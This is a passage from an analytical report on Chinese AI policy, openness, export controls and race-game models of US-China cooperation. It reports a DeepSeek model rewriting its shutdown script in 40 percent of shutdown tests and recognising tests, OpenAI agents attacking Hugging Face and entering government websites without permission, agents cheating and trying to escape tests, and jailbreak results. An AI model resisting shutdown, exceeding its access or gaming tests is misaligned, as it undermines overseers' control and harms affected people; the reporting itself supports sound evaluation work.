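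Another test would be to compare people from families that lost jobs in the north-east with people of similar age and income from the Pearl River Delta. If the layoffs created the fear, the first group should be more anxious about AI but just as eager to use it. Researchers could also study people who have no job to lose. Qian reports that retirees were among the thousands who queued outside technology companies in 2026 to have engineers install OpenClaw, an AI agent, on their phones. Fear of unemployment can't explain why retirees did this, but fear of being shut out of daily life could, since people in China who don't use mobile payments already struggle to pay in most shops.

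Whether people are enthusiastic about AI for its own sake or are only trying to keep up matters for international agreements. People who are only trying to keep up might welcome a limit on AI development, as long as it applied to everyone, while enthusiasts would lose something under it.

### Does public opinion change AI policy?

Public opinion matters for a treaty only if China's leaders respond to it. Some of the research Truex reviews is about the reverse, how policy affects opinion. Village elections, for example, increased trust in the lowest level of government, but mainly where villagers had a meaningful choice of candidates.

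Truex's discussion of Taiwan suggests that the public may have little influence on national strategy. In an online survey of more than 2,000 people, only about 55 percent considered unification by force acceptable. Truex expects some popular opposition to an invasion, but he thinks that if Xi ordered one, it would be mainly because of his own ambitions. An agreement on superintelligence is also a matter of national strategy, and most people have probably thought about it far less than about Taiwan, so leaders would have even more freedom to decide.

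Job losses might put more pressure on the government. During the layoffs of the 1990s, the state set up re-employment centres, gave tax breaks to businesses that hired displaced workers and introduced a minimum income for city residents. According to Qian, much of the money never reached the intended recipients. The government tried to make the reforms less painful but did not stop them. If it treated AI the same way, public anxiety would be more likely to lead to retraining and benefits than to slower development.

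During the recent OpenClaw craze, people rushed to install the agent despite repeated government warnings about security risks. Qian concludes that the government benefits from such enthusiasm but cannot meaningfully control its direction. The case doesn't quite prove that, because a warning is much weaker than a ban. It does suggest that many people feel free to ignore official advice about AI, though installing a program carries less political risk than criticising a policy.

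Qian doesn't report that any official relaxed a rule because the agent was popular, so the case isn't evidence that the public changed policy. But widespread use could make a later restriction harder to impose, since regulators would have to take away something people already rely on. The public may therefore influence AI policy more by installing programs than by answering surveys.

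## How open is Chinese AI research?

Leading Chinese AI companies publish more of their strongest models than their American rivals do, but they publish less about how those models behave in safety tests. The table grades each kind of information separately because a single label of "open" or "closed" would hide this difference. It compares DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai, Alibaba and ByteDance with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

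| Kind of information | Leading Chinese developers | Leading American developers |
|---|---|---|
| Research papers | Mostly open: companies publish the design of many top models | Partly open: the design of top models usually stays secret |
| Model weights | Mostly open, except at ByteDance and sometimes Alibaba | Closed for the strongest models |
| Training data and code | Closed | Closed |
| Safety test results | Rare, and usually later than the launch | Published for some major launches |
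| Safety frameworks (end of 2025) | None public at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba | Public at all three |
| Incident reports | Regulators receive them; few reach the public | Companies publish some |
| Unreleased models | Closed | Mostly closed |

Military AI work is largely secret in both countries. The Chinese government publishes its decisions on AI more readily than the arguments behind them.

### Papers, weights and the missing recipe

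Anyone with a model's weights and enough computing power can run, test or alter the model without asking its maker. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the full weights 11 days later (Cheung and Wang, 2026, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*). Downloads of Chinese open models overtook those of American ones in 2025, and developers have built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models.

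Companies publish weights partly because it is good for business, and they can withhold them for the same reason. A product director at Zhipu (now Z.ai), whose flagship model was closed in 2024, said DeepSeek's success had persuaded the company that it could give a model away and still earn money from related services. He added that Americans would not trust a Chinese company's online service unless the company was open. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba offered the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 only as an online service. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks Alibaba's reason was most likely commercial, since it has a large cloud business that needs customers. Alibaba went back to publishing the weights of its top models with Qwen 3.8.

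ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology, points out that developers who release a model's weights usually keep the training data, the software that prepares the data and the training code secret. This makes it harder for outsiders to judge some safety measures. Colville's *Closing in on Mythos 5* reports that Moonshot removed dangerous cyber-related material from a recent model's training data, but the model still scored within a few points of Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a key benchmark of cyber skill. Outsiders can measure that skill, but to find out how much difference the removal made, they would need that material or a second model trained with it.

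Chinese scientists are publishing more on AI safety. Concordia AI counted 57 papers on frontier model safety in April 2026, up from around 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Most of the research groups are at universities, so the count is a better guide to academic openness than to what companies disclose.

Company papers sometimes report safety problems. DeepSeek reported that attackers could "jailbreak" its model, or get past its safeguards, up to three times as often as comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic or OpenAI. Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* describes the figure as buried in the technical papers. DeepSeek said a separate risk control system had solved the problem, but researchers at China Media Project easily obtained instructions on DeepSeek's website for making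 fentanyl and anthrax.

### How often companies publish safety results

SemiAnalysis, an American technology research firm, has made the largest count of Chinese safety disclosures. It reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found published safety results specific to the model for 31 of them (3.6 percent), and only nine of those 31 had results available by launch day. It found no safety disclosure at all for 813, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*.

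SemiAnalysis counted a disclosure only if it gave a number or a substantive finding on something like harmful output, privacy or dangerous abilities. A general claim that the company had tested the model didn't count. The researchers also did not apply a flagship model's result to its other sizes and versions, according to Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), an Arabic report on the study. A company that published thorough tests of its flagship and then released nine smaller versions without new tests would therefore score 10 percent, though the flagship's results would probably still be some evidence of how the other nine behave. The count also goes back to 2021, when few developers anywhere tested for these dangers.

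So 3.6 percent is a poor estimate of how secretive companies are about their most important models. SemiAnalysis warns against using the percentages to rank companies by safety, and says that a missing result doesn't prove that no test was run. It gives no figure for American companies, which also release many versions of their models and might score low on the same count.

SemiAnalysis also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public tests of dangerous abilities that covered cyberattacks, biology and loss of control. The Indian Express notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have issued safety documents with some of their major models. These "system cards" or "model cards" describe a model's abilities, risks and test results.

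DeepSeek, for instance, has a public document on how it trains its models. The company says it runs safety evaluations, attacks its own models to find weaknesses and has internal systems for managing risk, but the document does not show whether any particular model passed the evaluations.

Independent experts also rated the Chinese companies lower in a December 2025 index by the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on AI risk. No company scored above the C range. Anthropic came first, slightly ahead of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The three Chinese companies, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, all scored in the D range and had no public safety framework, according to Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test*. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counted at least 12 companies worldwide that had one by then. At the Seoul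 summit 18 months earlier, Z.ai had promised to publish one.

These grades are a year old and measure safety practice as a whole, not just disclosure. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) also doesn't present American disclosure as a model. Its reviewers found that outside reviews of company tests were "far from independent" and that important kinds of risk received too little attention. Z.ai was one of two companies that had begun to share more about how they assess risk.

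### Tests by outsiders

Published weights let outsiders run some of the tests that a developer has not published. American and British government testers examined Moonshot's Kimi K3 and other recent Chinese models in 2026. Webster quotes their finding that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations, although it was much less skilled at them than the top American models.

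DeepSeek went further in the autumn and paid Concordia AI to test one of its models. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), published on 26 November, covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, manipulation and loss of control. It fills the gap that SemiAnalysis had found weeks earlier, at least for this model. But if "0813" means the model was released on 13 August, users had it for more than three months before they had the results.

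Some of the results are unflattering. In tests that involved shutting the model down, V4 Pro rewrote the shutdown script to prevent this in 40 percent of relevant cases. With guardrails (extra protections that an operator adds around a model), the share fell to 12 percent. Concordia also found that the model often seemed to recognise shutdown tests as tests, so neither figure is a certain guide to its behaviour in real use. Persistent jailbreak attacks lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. On most other measures it was less dangerous than the strongest models, and it could not carry out a complete cyberattack on a live target by itself.

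Concordia tested DeepSeek's model with and without its guardrails. The guardrails made the model more resistant to attack by 18 to 47 points, depending on the type of risk. Someone who downloads the weights can run the model without the guardrails, so a company can be open with its weights and leave users less safe. Testing only DeepSeek's own guarded service would provide little information about the risk from downloaded copies.

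DeepSeek commissioned the report, which is a reason for caution. According to Concordia, the company did not help design or interpret the tests and could not veto the findings, and the two sides agreed on the fee in advance. Concordia tested the model only by sending it requests and reading the replies. The report therefore can't show what DeepSeek's own engineers found before the launch, or whether they considered a delay.

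Concordia also runs the Frontier AI Risk Monitor, which regularly tests Chinese and American models for risks from cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control. It reports results by model family, so readers can see which company did badly. In an early edition, the highest risk score to date had risen within a year by 50 percent for loss of control, 38 percent for biology, 31 percent for cyberattacks and 17 percent for chemistry. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reported that risk scores for OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models had stayed low, while those for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax had peaked early and then improved. A second version of the platform started in July 2026. The next month, a headline in AI Safety in China said that risk scores had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Part of that rise may come from changes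 in the tests, since the platform was new.

The monitor is the closest thing to a common standard for both countries, and a Chinese group publishes it. It covers only models that outsiders can already use, so it can't provide warnings before a model's launch.

CAICT also tests models, but tells the public less about which ones failed. Its security tests of 15 coding models covered nine Qwen models, four of Zhipu's GLM models and two from DeepSeek. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) finds that most of CAICT's reported results do not name the model. For example, CAICT wrote that the harmful output of "a domestic reasoning large model" released in 2025 rose by 200 percent under attack. A regulator could ask CAICT which model this was, but a hospital choosing between Chinese models would have no way to find out.

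CAICT does sometimes name the models it studies. With the financial technology company Ant Group, it found that 6 percent of DeepSeek R1's reasoning touched on sensitive categories, and called this a new type of content security risk. The 2026 tests cover products including coding models, the platforms on which companies build models, AI features in smartphones, and software agents that automate security work. Companies register for the tests, and CAICT issues certificates and publicises results. Companies that expect to do badly may be able to avoid registering, so a list of certificates would tend to make the industry look safer than it is.

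### Incidents, unreleased models and military work

Chinese companies have to report certain incidents to the authorities. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers praised this requirement, along with rules on labelling AI-generated content, and thought such rules made Chinese companies more accountable than Western ones in some respects. According to ChinAI, Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing, has said that China's rules for frontier AI don't require regular attack testing and mainly rely on researchers' ethics and "timely reporting to the government". The public and foreign scientists don't see what companies report to the government, so they can't tell how much is reported.

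American companies have made some serious incidents public. In August 2026, OpenAI published a technical report on how its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, during a test in July, so foreign researchers could study what the agents did. No Chinese company seems to have published anything as detailed about an incident of its own. Chinese companies may have had no such incidents, or they may not have disclosed them.

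Outsiders know least about models that a company has built but not released. Anthropic let only organisations it trusted use Mythos but announced that it could find serious security flaws, so the public heard about the danger before most people could use the model. Chinese companies have less to hide if, like Moonshot, they publish their best model soon after finishing it, but outsiders cannot check whether they do.

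This uncertainty adds to American suspicion. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* describes a fear in Washington that China has a secret advantage that benchmarks miss, although evaluations over the past year have consistently shown Chinese models lagging. China's reported shortage of computing power gives some reason to doubt that it has such an advantage. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5 percent of America's computing power, according to Cheung and Wang. He had a motive to stress the shortage, since the investors' money could buy more computing power. Still, a secret model far ahead of the published ones would need a great deal of computing power, which Chinese companies say they lack and could otherwise use to serve paying customers.

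Outsiders can learn very little about military work from open weights. Cheung and Wang explain that open models appeal to Beijing partly because the armed forces can run them offline and retrain them on classified data. Foreign analysts can download the original model, but not the army's retrained version. China's new export-control draft would ban the export of high-performing AI agents meant mainly for defence. Officials evidently consider such agents possible, but the draft contains no information about what the army has.

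### Limits on people and access

Some reports suggest that China also restricts AI researchers' travel. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, for fear that they would reveal secrets or that American officials would detain them. The news site The Information reported soon afterwards that some DeepSeek employees could not travel freely because the company's owner held their passports. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, and neither described a general ban on AI researchers leaving China. They are also too old to show what the rules are now. Chinese scientists have continued to meet foreign colleagues at conferences in Shanghai.

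The United States also limits Chinese access. *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the risk consultancy RANE, reports that the Commerce Department blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026. The order covered all foreigners, including British and Japanese researchers. Webster calls the American effort to control access "somewhat confused".

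Older American controls on chips matter more to Chinese laboratories. Graylin and colleagues report that people at the 2026 Shanghai conference told Graylin their main grievances were export controls and the "entity list", a list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. By July, politicians in Washington were also discussing a ban on open-weight models from particular countries. Both governments have considered keeping their own best models from the other side.

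### What the export-control draft covers

China's most important recent step towards closing its research began in June 2026, when the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) started meeting secretly with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on foreign access to advanced models. Reuters revealed the meetings in July, citing three unnamed people, and Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* examines the Reuters article line by line. China had published no rule at that point. RANE adds that officials had discussed making leaks of AI technology an offence under the National Security Law.

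On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed, in Announcement 48, adding 40 technologies to the catalogue of those that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. Of these, 23 concern AI and the rest medicine and solar power. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal counts six bans and 17 licence requirements among the AI entries, in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026).

For large models, a licence would cover the weights, key checkpoints (copies saved during training), source code, architecture, and methods for making training or use more efficient. A model falls under the rule if it meets any one of three tests.

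The first test, a threshold of 10^26 training operations, would cover no Chinese model released by 20 October. ChinaTalk cites the research group Epoch AI, which estimates that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. The 10^26 figure also appears in American rules, including a 2023 order by President Biden, and MOFCOM said it had consulted international practice.

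The size test covers more models than the compute threshold does. Four Chinese models, including Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max, have at least two trillion parameters. Models this large can stay below the compute threshold because many Chinese models use only a small share of their parameters at a time, a design called mixture of experts. A common rule of thumb puts training operations at six times the number of active parameters times the number of tokens, the word fragments a model learns from. A model that has two trillion parameters but uses 100 billion for each token, and trains on 30 trillion tokens, would need 6 × 100 billion × 30 trillion, or 1.8 × 10^25 operations, which is well below the threshold. Alibaba plans models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), so the size test will probably cover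 more Chinese models every year.

The global top-ten test is the vaguest. The draft doesn't specify who does the ranking. It accepts rankings on overall performance, special skills, frequency of use, training efficiency or safety, so on a literal reading a company could need a licence because its model was among the ten safest in the world.

The proposed bans cover technology that MOFCOM considers too sensitive to leave China at all. This includes AI that writes and disguises malicious code, models trained on "core data" (data whose leak could gravely harm the state or the economy), and agents built for defence, central government systems or critical infrastructure. The bans would also cover some systems for detecting deepfakes.

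How a company shares its technology matters as much as how powerful the technology is. The table is based on National Law Review (2026), which sets out MOFCOM's explanations.

| What a Chinese company does with a model above a threshold | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Lets foreigners use it through a website, app or other online service | No control |
| Shares technology that is already public | No control |
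| Publishes the weights of a new model | Automatic licence |
| Does joint research using resources abroad | Automatic licence |
| Runs the model in its own data centre abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Gives the weights to a foreign customer | Ordinary export licence |
| Exports a model from a banned category | Forbidden, with no exceptions |

The exemption for public technology doesn't cover a first release. According to National Law Review, a new model's weights are not yet public when the company uploads them, so the company would need the automatic licence. Once the weights are public, anyone can pass them on.

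Automatic licences are supposed to be quick. Global Times reported that MOFCOM's spokesperson said companies could export once they had registered. But Colville found no established procedure for automatic licences in technology exports. China has used them for imported goods since 2004, and they usually take ten working days. Z.ai chose to hold back GLM-5.3 for about as long.

Since 16 October, companies with listed technology have had to register before selling it abroad, licensing it for use abroad or coming under foreign control. Registration requires notice but not approval. It is less clear whether the rule applies to open releases. The registration form asks about exports made without a contract, and ChinaTalk thinks this may refer to open releases. Akin, an American law firm, calls the range of activities that companies must register "unsettled" in *New Chinese Export Control Measures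 Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

Comments on the draft closed on 15 November, and China does not appear to have published a final catalogue by early December. *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026), posted by the Korean law firm Yulchon on 1 December, says officials will set the final scope after the comment period. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted two days later, still describes a proposal. Law firms sometimes post articles weeks after writing them, so this is only modest evidence that the catalogue had not been finalised. The duty to register lasts until the new catalogue takes effect.

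### Is China closing its models?

People who fear closure point to how much the draft covers. The Indian Express' *China's AI export order is a switch, not a wall* argues that the draft's thresholds would catch almost any leading Chinese model, dangerous or not. The draft also covers advanced chip design and large computing clusters, which have great commercial value but would not by themselves help a criminal misuse AI. It requires a licence for model weights, which would make foreign users independent, but not for online services, which keep them dependent on a Chinese provider. On this view, Beijing has given itself the power to slow or stop open releases and promised not to use it for now.

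China has used the catalogue this way before. It added algorithms to the list in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the American business. The registration rule on foreign control seems to be aimed at similar deals. In December 2025, Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore, and the Chinese authorities had the deal reversed. ChinaTalk expects the new rules to give officials a simpler way to stop such sales.

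The other reading is that China wants to control a few sensitive technologies and keep publishing the rest. MOFCOM said the rules would prevent misuse, keep AI under human control and support open-source work. Chinese analysts told Global Times that the revision was a routine update that would not impede international exchange. One would expect officials and a state newspaper to say this, but some outsiders agree. AI Safety in China headlined its analysis "not the end of open weight". Colville thinks the priority is to monitor exports rather than obstruct them, though he also thinks the rules give the government new leverage over companies.

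The draft is milder than some proposals by Chinese scholars. At a roundtable of the Supreme People's Court in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested three levels of control. Companies would only have to file a notice for basic open-source technology, while frontier technology would need a security assessment and face real export controls. Technology vital to national security would in principle stay closed. MOFCOM's bans resemble the top level, but MOFCOM offered an automatic licence where Chen wanted an assessment. If officials mainly feared that criminals would misuse the strongest open models, an automatic licence would do little to prevent this, because it doesn't require anyone to find the model safe.

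Companies' actions since October fit the milder reading so far. Four days after the announcement, DeepSeek published DeepInfer, software that makes AI models run more efficiently, although Colville thinks the draft rule might cover it. In November the state-backed World Internet Conference made open source its main theme. But companies also had a reason to publish quickly, since anything they publish before the rule takes effect counts as public and won't be controlled.

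Both readings could be right at different times. Thorbecke writes in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is making clear that it can cut off the flow of open AI, but isn't doing so. Webster thinks officials have not yet decided how to balance openness against control, and expects them to act only when a risk they can't otherwise reduce outweighs the economic and reputational benefits of openness. The first application for an automatic licence for a large model will be a better test of MOFCOM's intentions than the wording of the draft. A licence within hours would suggest that MOFCOM mainly wants a record, while a long wait or a request for changes would suggest that it wants a say in what companies release.

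Neither reading explains why Chinese companies publish so few safety results. The large-model controls cover weights, code and training methods, so a company could still publish how often jailbreaks worked on its model or how often the model resisted shutdown. According to SemiAnalysis, China's binding rules don't require frontier developers to publish such risk assessments. DeepSeek's decision to commission Concordia suggests that a Chinese company can publish uncomfortable results when it wants to.

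## Does secrecy in AI research make cooperation harder?

Secrecy makes it much harder for two countries to limit their most powerful AI systems, because each needs evidence that the other is keeping its promise. It does less harm to joint work on safety methods. Openness can also do harm, because a country that learns how close its rival is may cut corners to stay ahead, and inspectors checking one promise may learn other secrets.

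### Who makes the claim, and what it assumes

In September 2026 David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, said it would be impossible to check whether China kept a promise about AI, and contrasted this with the Cold War. "We don't have trust and we can't verify," he said, as quoted in Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). Homeland Security News Wire's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, a commentary on accidents, says "Chinese labs have an opacity problem." The Korea Times column *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) proposes a more modest goal, that each side should see enough of the other's fears and safety work to keep suspicion from becoming an excuse for reckless speed.

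The argument behind these statements has three premises. Cooperation requires each side to know something about the other, closed research hides that information, and no other source provides it. The argument fails if any premise is false, and whether they are all true depends on what the two countries want to do together.

| Kind of cooperation | What each side has to know | Where else it can find out | Harm from closed research |
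|---|---|---|---|
| Shared safety research | Whether a method works | Trying the method on its own models | Little |
| Incident warning | What happened, and whether it was an accident | The victims; intelligence agencies | Moderate |
| Common standards | The other side's rules and test methods | Published rules; tests of open models | Little for writing standards, more for accepting test results |
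| Mutual limits on development | What the other side is training but has not released | Intelligence agencies; satellites, to a small extent | Great |

Closed politics, rather than closed research, hides some of what foreign governments want to know. Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, says the Chinese debate about AI is quiet because of "control, not consent". Even if every Chinese company published its test results, Americans wouldn't know what Chinese citizens would say in a free debate, or what the Politburo would accept in a treaty. Critics of closed research sometimes blame laboratories for this secrecy.

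### Four kinds of cooperation

Secrecy about AI models doesn't always prevent shared safety research. If Chinese scientists publish a way to detect that a model is resisting shutdown, American scientists can try it on an American model without knowing anything about the Chinese one. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) points out that rivals often work together on AI research. It measures the risk of such work by whether it would advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information or give someone a chance to do harm. A government may therefore refuse to share a safety method for fear that it would help the other side too much, and more openness wouldn't remove that fear.

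RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) describes how the United States helped the Soviet Union during the Cold War with permissive action links, locks that keep anyone without the code from using a nuclear weapon. The two governments were hiding a great deal from each other, but RAND thinks earlier contact between them made this help possible, and that a lack of contact hindered similar help for China and Pakistan. If so, regular meetings between experts may do more for this kind of cooperation than general openness.

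Warnings about AI incidents depend on disclosure by the country that has the accident. Xiao (2026), of Tsinghua University, worries in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that one country could mistake the other's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack and retaliate. Xiao suggests starting with named emergency contacts in each government. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that the US and China have discussed a notification system for AI incidents that threaten national security. Such a system doesn't require companies to tell the public anything. Chinese companies already have to report serious incidents to the authorities, who could pass a warning on.

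Secrecy can make it harder for one country to believe another's warning about an AI accident. An American official who hears that a Chinese AI agent broke into a power company by accident would be more likely to believe it if Chinese laboratories had a record of frank incident reports. Homeland Security News Wire reports that Z.ai published a list of security flaws found by its GLM-5.3 model, then took it down and said future findings would go through state databases. The commentary infers that the government may stop laboratories from disclosing what they want to disclose, which is plausible, though the company may have had its own reasons. It also finds that papers by Chinese laboratories in 2026 describe agents that cheated and tried to break out of tests, so some bad news does get published.

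American companies can also be slow to disclose incidents. OpenAI publicly apologized to Australia, and its chief strategy officer told a parliamentary inquiry there that the company should have informed the government sooner about agents that accessed government websites without permission.

China and the United States can write common standards without access to each other's laboratories, because both already publish rules and many test methods. Secrecy becomes a problem when one country has to accept the other's test results. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst interviewed in The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*, says Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but the rules don't give independent evaluators ongoing access to laboratories during development. Foreigners would therefore have to take the regulator's word.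 American law doesn't require such an evaluator either, although Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has proposed one.

All three premises are strongest for mutual limits on development. A country that promises not to train a certain kind of model could break the promise long before it released anything. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models companies that agree to slow down but can see each other's progress only after a delay. A longer delay lets a company build a bigger lead before its rival responds, which makes breaking the agreement more tempting. This applies equally to American companies.

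Secrecy may be partly a result of rivalry, however. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing is likely to promote secrecy. If so, a country that became more open but kept racing might soon become secretive again. Xiao calls the main obstacles to cooperation against terrorists and criminals "less technical than political", and asks both governments to avoid new sanctions just before they talk. As a scholar in Beijing, Xiao has reasons to stress sanctions, but seems right that technical obstacles matter less, since scientists from both countries have discussed these dangers for years.

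### What a disclosure has to prove

A simple game shows which disclosures could help. Suppose two countries must each decide, without seeing the other's choice, whether to hold back on superintelligence or race towards it. The table gives invented payoffs for the country that is choosing.

| | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Both countries do best if both hold back, with a payoff of 4 each. A country gets 3 if it races alone, 2 if both race, and 0 if it holds back alone. If *p* is the probability that the other country holds back, then holding back is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Holding back is therefore the better choice only if *p* is above 2/3. A country that thinks the other is equally likely to hold back or race will race, even though it would prefer that both hold back.

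Suppose the other country can disclose something, such as a safety report. Of 200 such countries, 100 are holding back and 100 are racing. If 90 of the restrained countries and 30 of the racers make the disclosure, 90 of the 120 that disclose are restrained. A country that sees the disclosure should then raise its probability that the other is holding back from 0.5 to 0.75, which is enough to make holding back worthwhile. But if 60 of the racers disclose too, only 90 of 150 are restrained, so the probability rises only to 0.6 and the country still races.

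To show restraint, then, a country has to disclose something that a racer would not. If its rival starts out thinking that restraint and racing are equally likely, the disclosure is convincing enough only if restrained countries are more than twice as likely as racers to make it. If the rival starts out thinking there is only a one in four chance that the country is restrained, they have to be more than six times as likely.

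Much apparent openness does not show that a government or company isn't racing to build more powerful AI, because one that is racing could do the same things. A racing government can give speeches about human control. A racing company can publish a model's weights to attract customers, or pay for an honest safety test of its previous model while it trains a stronger one. Either would be far more convincing if it let the other side check the records of its largest data centres, because those records would show whether it was racing.

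In the game, a country that is holding back but stays silent out of habit also looks very likely to be racing. In the first example, 10 restrained countries and 70 racers disclose nothing, so a country that sees no disclosure should lower its belief that the other is restrained to 0.125. Cooperation also requires both sides to be convinced of the other's restraint. If China's disclosures satisfied Washington but OpenAI's and Anthropic's did not satisfy Beijing, China would race and the United States would end up with the payoff of 0.

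The result depends on the assumption that racing against a restrained rival is worth less than joint restraint. If it is worth 5 instead of 3, the expected value of racing is 2 + 3*p*, which is more than 4*p* whatever *p* is. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is always the better choice and proof of the other side's restraint won't change either side's decision. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) attributes this view to people who want their country to race, and rejects it. It argues that racing isn't in a country's own interest, because it raises the risk of catastrophe and makes the opponent more likely to race.

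Which picture fits China depends partly on what its leaders believe. A government that expects a superintelligence built in haste to escape everyone's control has little to gain from being first, so the figure of 3 makes sense. A government that sees loss of control as a remote problem, as CAICT did in 2025, might put the figure at 5. In that case transparency could still support an agreement, but only if it exposed cheating quickly enough for the other side to respond.

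### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

The best-known objection to transparency comes from a model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly drawn capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works without causing a disaster.

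In a contest between two teams, suppose each has a capability between 0 and 2 and considers its rival's success as bad as a disaster. If each team knows only its own capability, its best choice is to set its safety level at half that number. A team with a capability of 1.8 chooses a safety level of 0.9 and runs a 10 percent risk of disaster.

If the capabilities are public and the rival's is 1.7, the same team cuts its safety to 0.1. Its score is then 1.7, which the rival can match only by taking no precautions. With any more safety, the leader would risk being overtaken. The chance of disaster is now 90 percent, although only the teams' knowledge has changed. But if the rival's capability turns out to be 0.6, the leader can choose complete safety, which it would not have done without knowing this.

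So public information helps when rivals are far apart and hurts when they are close. Averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have, the formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity between teams (0 to 1) | Highest possible capability | Each knows only its own capability | Both capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 8% | 23% |
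| 0.5 | 2 | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 56% | 42% |

The last row shows that openness can be safer when enmity is lower and capability matters less compared with cutting corners. In every case, teams are safest when they don't know anyone's capability, even their own.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes one of the model's strongest assumptions, that the team with the higher score always wins. It adds luck, and uses a number called decisiveness to measure how reliably a small lead wins the race. When decisiveness is high and the two states are bitter rivals, public information is more dangerous than private information, as Armstrong and colleagues found. When decisiveness is lower, public information is safer, because a state gains less by cutting corners against a close rival. In the paper's main example, the change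 happens at a decisiveness of 6, but nobody has measured the figure for AI. Someone who believes that whoever builds superintelligence first wins everything, and that more computing power reliably gets you there, would expect it to be high.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with history. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The Americans couldn't check, believed they were far behind, and built missiles quickly. By 1961 they had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Better information would have calmed that race, but the launch of the satellite Sputnik intensified competition by showing Americans that a close rival had moved ahead. They hurried to launch their own satellite within four months. The researchers chose one case to fit each combination of openness and distance, so the cases are more useful for explaining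 the mechanism than for testing it.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some support to the worry about close races. In the experiment, pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The researchers varied how risky the unsafe option was, but participants' choices depended more on the state of the race than on the level of risk. A government that learns it is behind might react the same way, although ministers have more advisers and more to lose than the participants did.

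These results are a good reason to be careful about *what* countries disclose, but a weaker reason to oppose transparency in general. Both race models define information as knowledge of a rival's capability, and neither lets teams make an agreement and check it. The models therefore don't cover evidence that a rival has stopped training a dangerous model. Armstrong and colleagues add in a footnote that secrecy can make it harder to build trust when teams need an agreement.

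Open weights are a difficult case because they show what a developer can build but don't prove that it is exercising restraint. Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 showed how close China was to the American frontier, and Xiao describes the shock this caused in Silicon Valley. In the race models, this is public information about a close rival, but the release did not show what Moonshot was training next.

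Publishing a model's weights can also spread its dangers. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cites an evaluation in which an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2.5, refused requests for help with biological weapons less reliably than American models did. However, Xiao writes that an open model from Z.ai helped contain the OpenAI agent that attacked Hugging Face. Publishing more weights would help foreign testers but do little for a treaty that limits development.

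### What inspection gives away

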